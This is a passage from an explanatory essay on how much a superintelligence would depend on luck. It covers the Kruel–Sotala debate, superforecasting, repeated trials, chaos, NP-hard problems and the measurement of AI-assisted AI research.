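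His readers objected that small things are stronger for their weight, whoever designs them. If an ant were 1,000 times as long, it would weigh a billion times as much, but the cross-section of its legs would be only a million times as large, so it would be a thousandth as strong for its weight. It couldn't breathe either, because ants take in air through their outer shell. Readers also mentioned cars, trains and boats, which are faster than animals and keep going for longer. Yudkowsky has a similar list, in which the wheel beats the cheetah and the Saturn V rocket beats the falcon.

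Whether the eagle or the 747 flies better depends on the evaluator, and neither answer shows how much luck went into the design. The number of attempts is more relevant. Only 66 years passed between the Wright brothers' first powered flight and the Moon landing, while insects have been flying for over 300 million years. But engineers had seen birds, so they knew something heavier than air could fly. Flight was a known unknown, and the comparison shows how much intelligence helps when the goal is clear. Human brains likewise prove that human-level intelligence is possible, but engineers have no example of a superintelligence to study.

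Kruel's other example is altruism. Evolution produced animals that help others to their own detriment, although the benefit isn't evident from the individual's position, and he thinks human designers have not matched this. His readers replied that much human kindness benefits the person who is kind, and that simple selection explains much of the rest. Full siblings share half of their genes on average, so a gene that makes an animal help its siblings can spread if the help adds more than twice as much to their reproduction as it takes from the helper's. This can happen one family at a time, without any special ingenuity. People have also designed arrangements that benefit a group when no member would adopt them alone, such as compulsory insurance. Altruism is therefore poor evidence that evolution is nearly as good a designer as intelligence.

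### How much more could an expert see?

Differences between people give some idea of how much success depends on ability. Sotala discusses a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. The best, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more information. Sotala argues that if a small advantage in method lets someone forecast three times as far ahead, a machine that can keep many more factors in mind might gain a good deal.

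Superforecasters showed no ability to predict shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Once the attacks had happened, though, such forecasters could answer questions about the consequences, like whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Similarly, a superintelligence might still need luck to find the first sign of an unknown unknown, but much less luck to work out what followed.

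Sotala also cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1 per cent of ability, 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter later earned patents, compared with 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter and 1 per cent of the general population. In a group selected at the one-in-10,000 level, 19 per cent did. So the benefits of ability do not seem to level off within the human range. But people with more talent may also attempt more inventions and find it easier to get money for them, so the patent figures don't show how much more likely each attempt was to succeed.

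Sotala agrees that prediction has limits, but sees no reason why people should already be close to them. He is answering critics who argue that the world is too unpredictable for much more intelligence to be useful. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, use little energy and work with slow nerve cells. It would be a coincidence if these biological limits fell exactly where greater intelligence stops being useful.

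### Buying more attempts

A superintelligence could also make up for poor odds with numbers. If each independent trial has one chance in 10,000 of success, 30,000 trials will succeed at least once 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A searcher needs about 3/*p* trials for a 95 per cent chance of success, where *p* is the chance per trial. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and each trial takes a cent's worth of computing, the search needs 30,000 trials and costs $300. A machine with that budget depends far less on luck than a person who can afford only one trial.

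The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but copies of the same machine may share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the answer contradicts an assumption they all share. The chance of success after 30,000 trials then falls from 95 to 57 per cent, and more trials can never raise it above 60. The 25 models that mostly compared time to a river or a weaver show that today's language models already have this weakness.

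Physical experiments can also be too slow. If each trial takes a month and 100 laboratories work side by side, 30,000 trials take 25 years. Kruel emphasizes such delays, arguing that an AI without advanced nanotechnology would have to buy chips, persuade people to build factories and wait for the rest of the economy, and that it couldn't speed this up with abilities it had not yet gained. Like the delayed neutrons, these waits could keep growth slow even if each improvement led to more than one further improvement.

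Finally, an unreliable evaluator does more damage when real successes are rare. With these odds, 30,000 trials contain about three successes on average, and an evaluator that wrongly approves one failure in 100 would also approve about 300 failures. Putting the approved results through a second, independent test of the same quality would leave about three successes and three failures.

### Chaos

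Some limits might remain no matter how intelligent the searcher is. Heninger and Johnson examine *chaos*, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and season. If errors double every day, making the measurements 1,000 times as precise extends the forecast by only ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more.

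Chaos can also amplify quantum uncertainty until it affects things people can see. A superintelligence might never use true randomness in its own reasoning and still be unable to predict a world that contains it. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for this reason, because nerve cells can behave chaotically. If so, it would be harder for a machine to manipulate people precisely over a long period. Heninger and Johnson say it is still an unsolved question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

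Patterns in chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not. For example, we can't forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but we can look up how often it rains there. In more complicated cases, the pattern itself changes unpredictably. A superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the information that chaos destroys.

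Chaos matters less to an inventor than to a forecaster. Engineers can choose designs whose behaviour doesn't depend on small details, and an aircraft's controls can correct for turbulence that nobody predicted. Sotala similarly argues that no single plan can allow for every contingency, but that experts do well by reacting to events as they happen. Chaos therefore rules out Laplace's all-seeing intelligence, but it doesn't show that luck would hold back a machine that can adjust as it goes.

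### Problems that stay hard

Several readers of Kruel's post thought that computer science might limit self-improvement. Designing a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. Clever methods avoid checking most routes, but the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that no such method exists, in which case a superintelligence couldn't find one either, but nobody has proved it.

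This limits self-improvement less than it may seem. The theory is about guaranteed solutions to the hardest cases, while a chip designer can usually accept a circuit that is nearly the best. One reader noted that real cases may also contain regularities that make them easier, and another pointed out that a system could keep improving by solving many easier problems.

A searcher can sometimes reach its goal without solving the hard problem. For example, no machine could find the code to a suitcase with a forty-digit lock, but a machine might open the suitcase by removing the hinges. A proof that a problem is hard applies only to the problem as stated and doesn't rule out a different route to the same goal, though finding that route may also take luck.

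### Facts that only an experiment can supply

A searcher can't deduce facts that its program and data leave open, however well it reasons. Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments it needs, as it did with the electronic lock, where each guess halved the remaining codes. But there may be no experiment that rules out half of the hypotheses. The catch on the real suitcase, for example, doesn't show whether the code is higher or lower than the one tried.

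Sotala and Kruel disagree about how much new experience a machine would need. Kruel imagines a computer simulation of an adult man who wants to become good at seduction and has only an Internet connection. The man would need some kind of body, at least on screen, and a great deal of feedback from other people. Sotala replies that a machine could learn from the vast record of human interaction already online. Chess players do something similar when they guess a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then look it up. They spend more time on this than on playing opponents.

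Recorded data can save a searcher from repeating experiments, but only if someone happened to record the relevant facts. William Farr's tables of cholera deaths, for example, had no data on microbes. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, while mathematics and software security would need little contact with the outside world. He suggests that a machine might gain enough ability from such subjects alone. This is plausible for an AI that improves its software, since it can test a program within seconds, but an AI designing a new kind of chip will eventually have to build one and test it.

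### Machines that do AI research

Watching AI systems improve AI would directly test the searchlight argument. Systems that edit their own code don't yet provide this test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, leaves its language model unchanged, so its gains come from making better use of the same model.

We also can't work out *h*/*g* from the share of AI research that machines carry out. If machines do 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, a project takes 28 per cent of the time it used to. Even infinitely fast machines couldn't reduce this below 20 per cent. Luck may well matter most in the part left to people, such as deciding which question to study or noticing that an odd result is important.

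Tests on set research questions avoid some of this difficulty, but whoever sets the test has already found a question worth answering. A machine that succeeds has answered a question that people knew was open, as GPT-6 Astra did with the Erdős problems.

Companies can also measure whether their own models improve faster once AI helps build them. But a company that brings in better AI researchers often buys more computing power in the same year. Both speed up progress, computing power by allowing more trials and better researchers by making each trial more likely to succeed. The company can't tell how much each contributed unless it counts its failed attempts as well as its successes.
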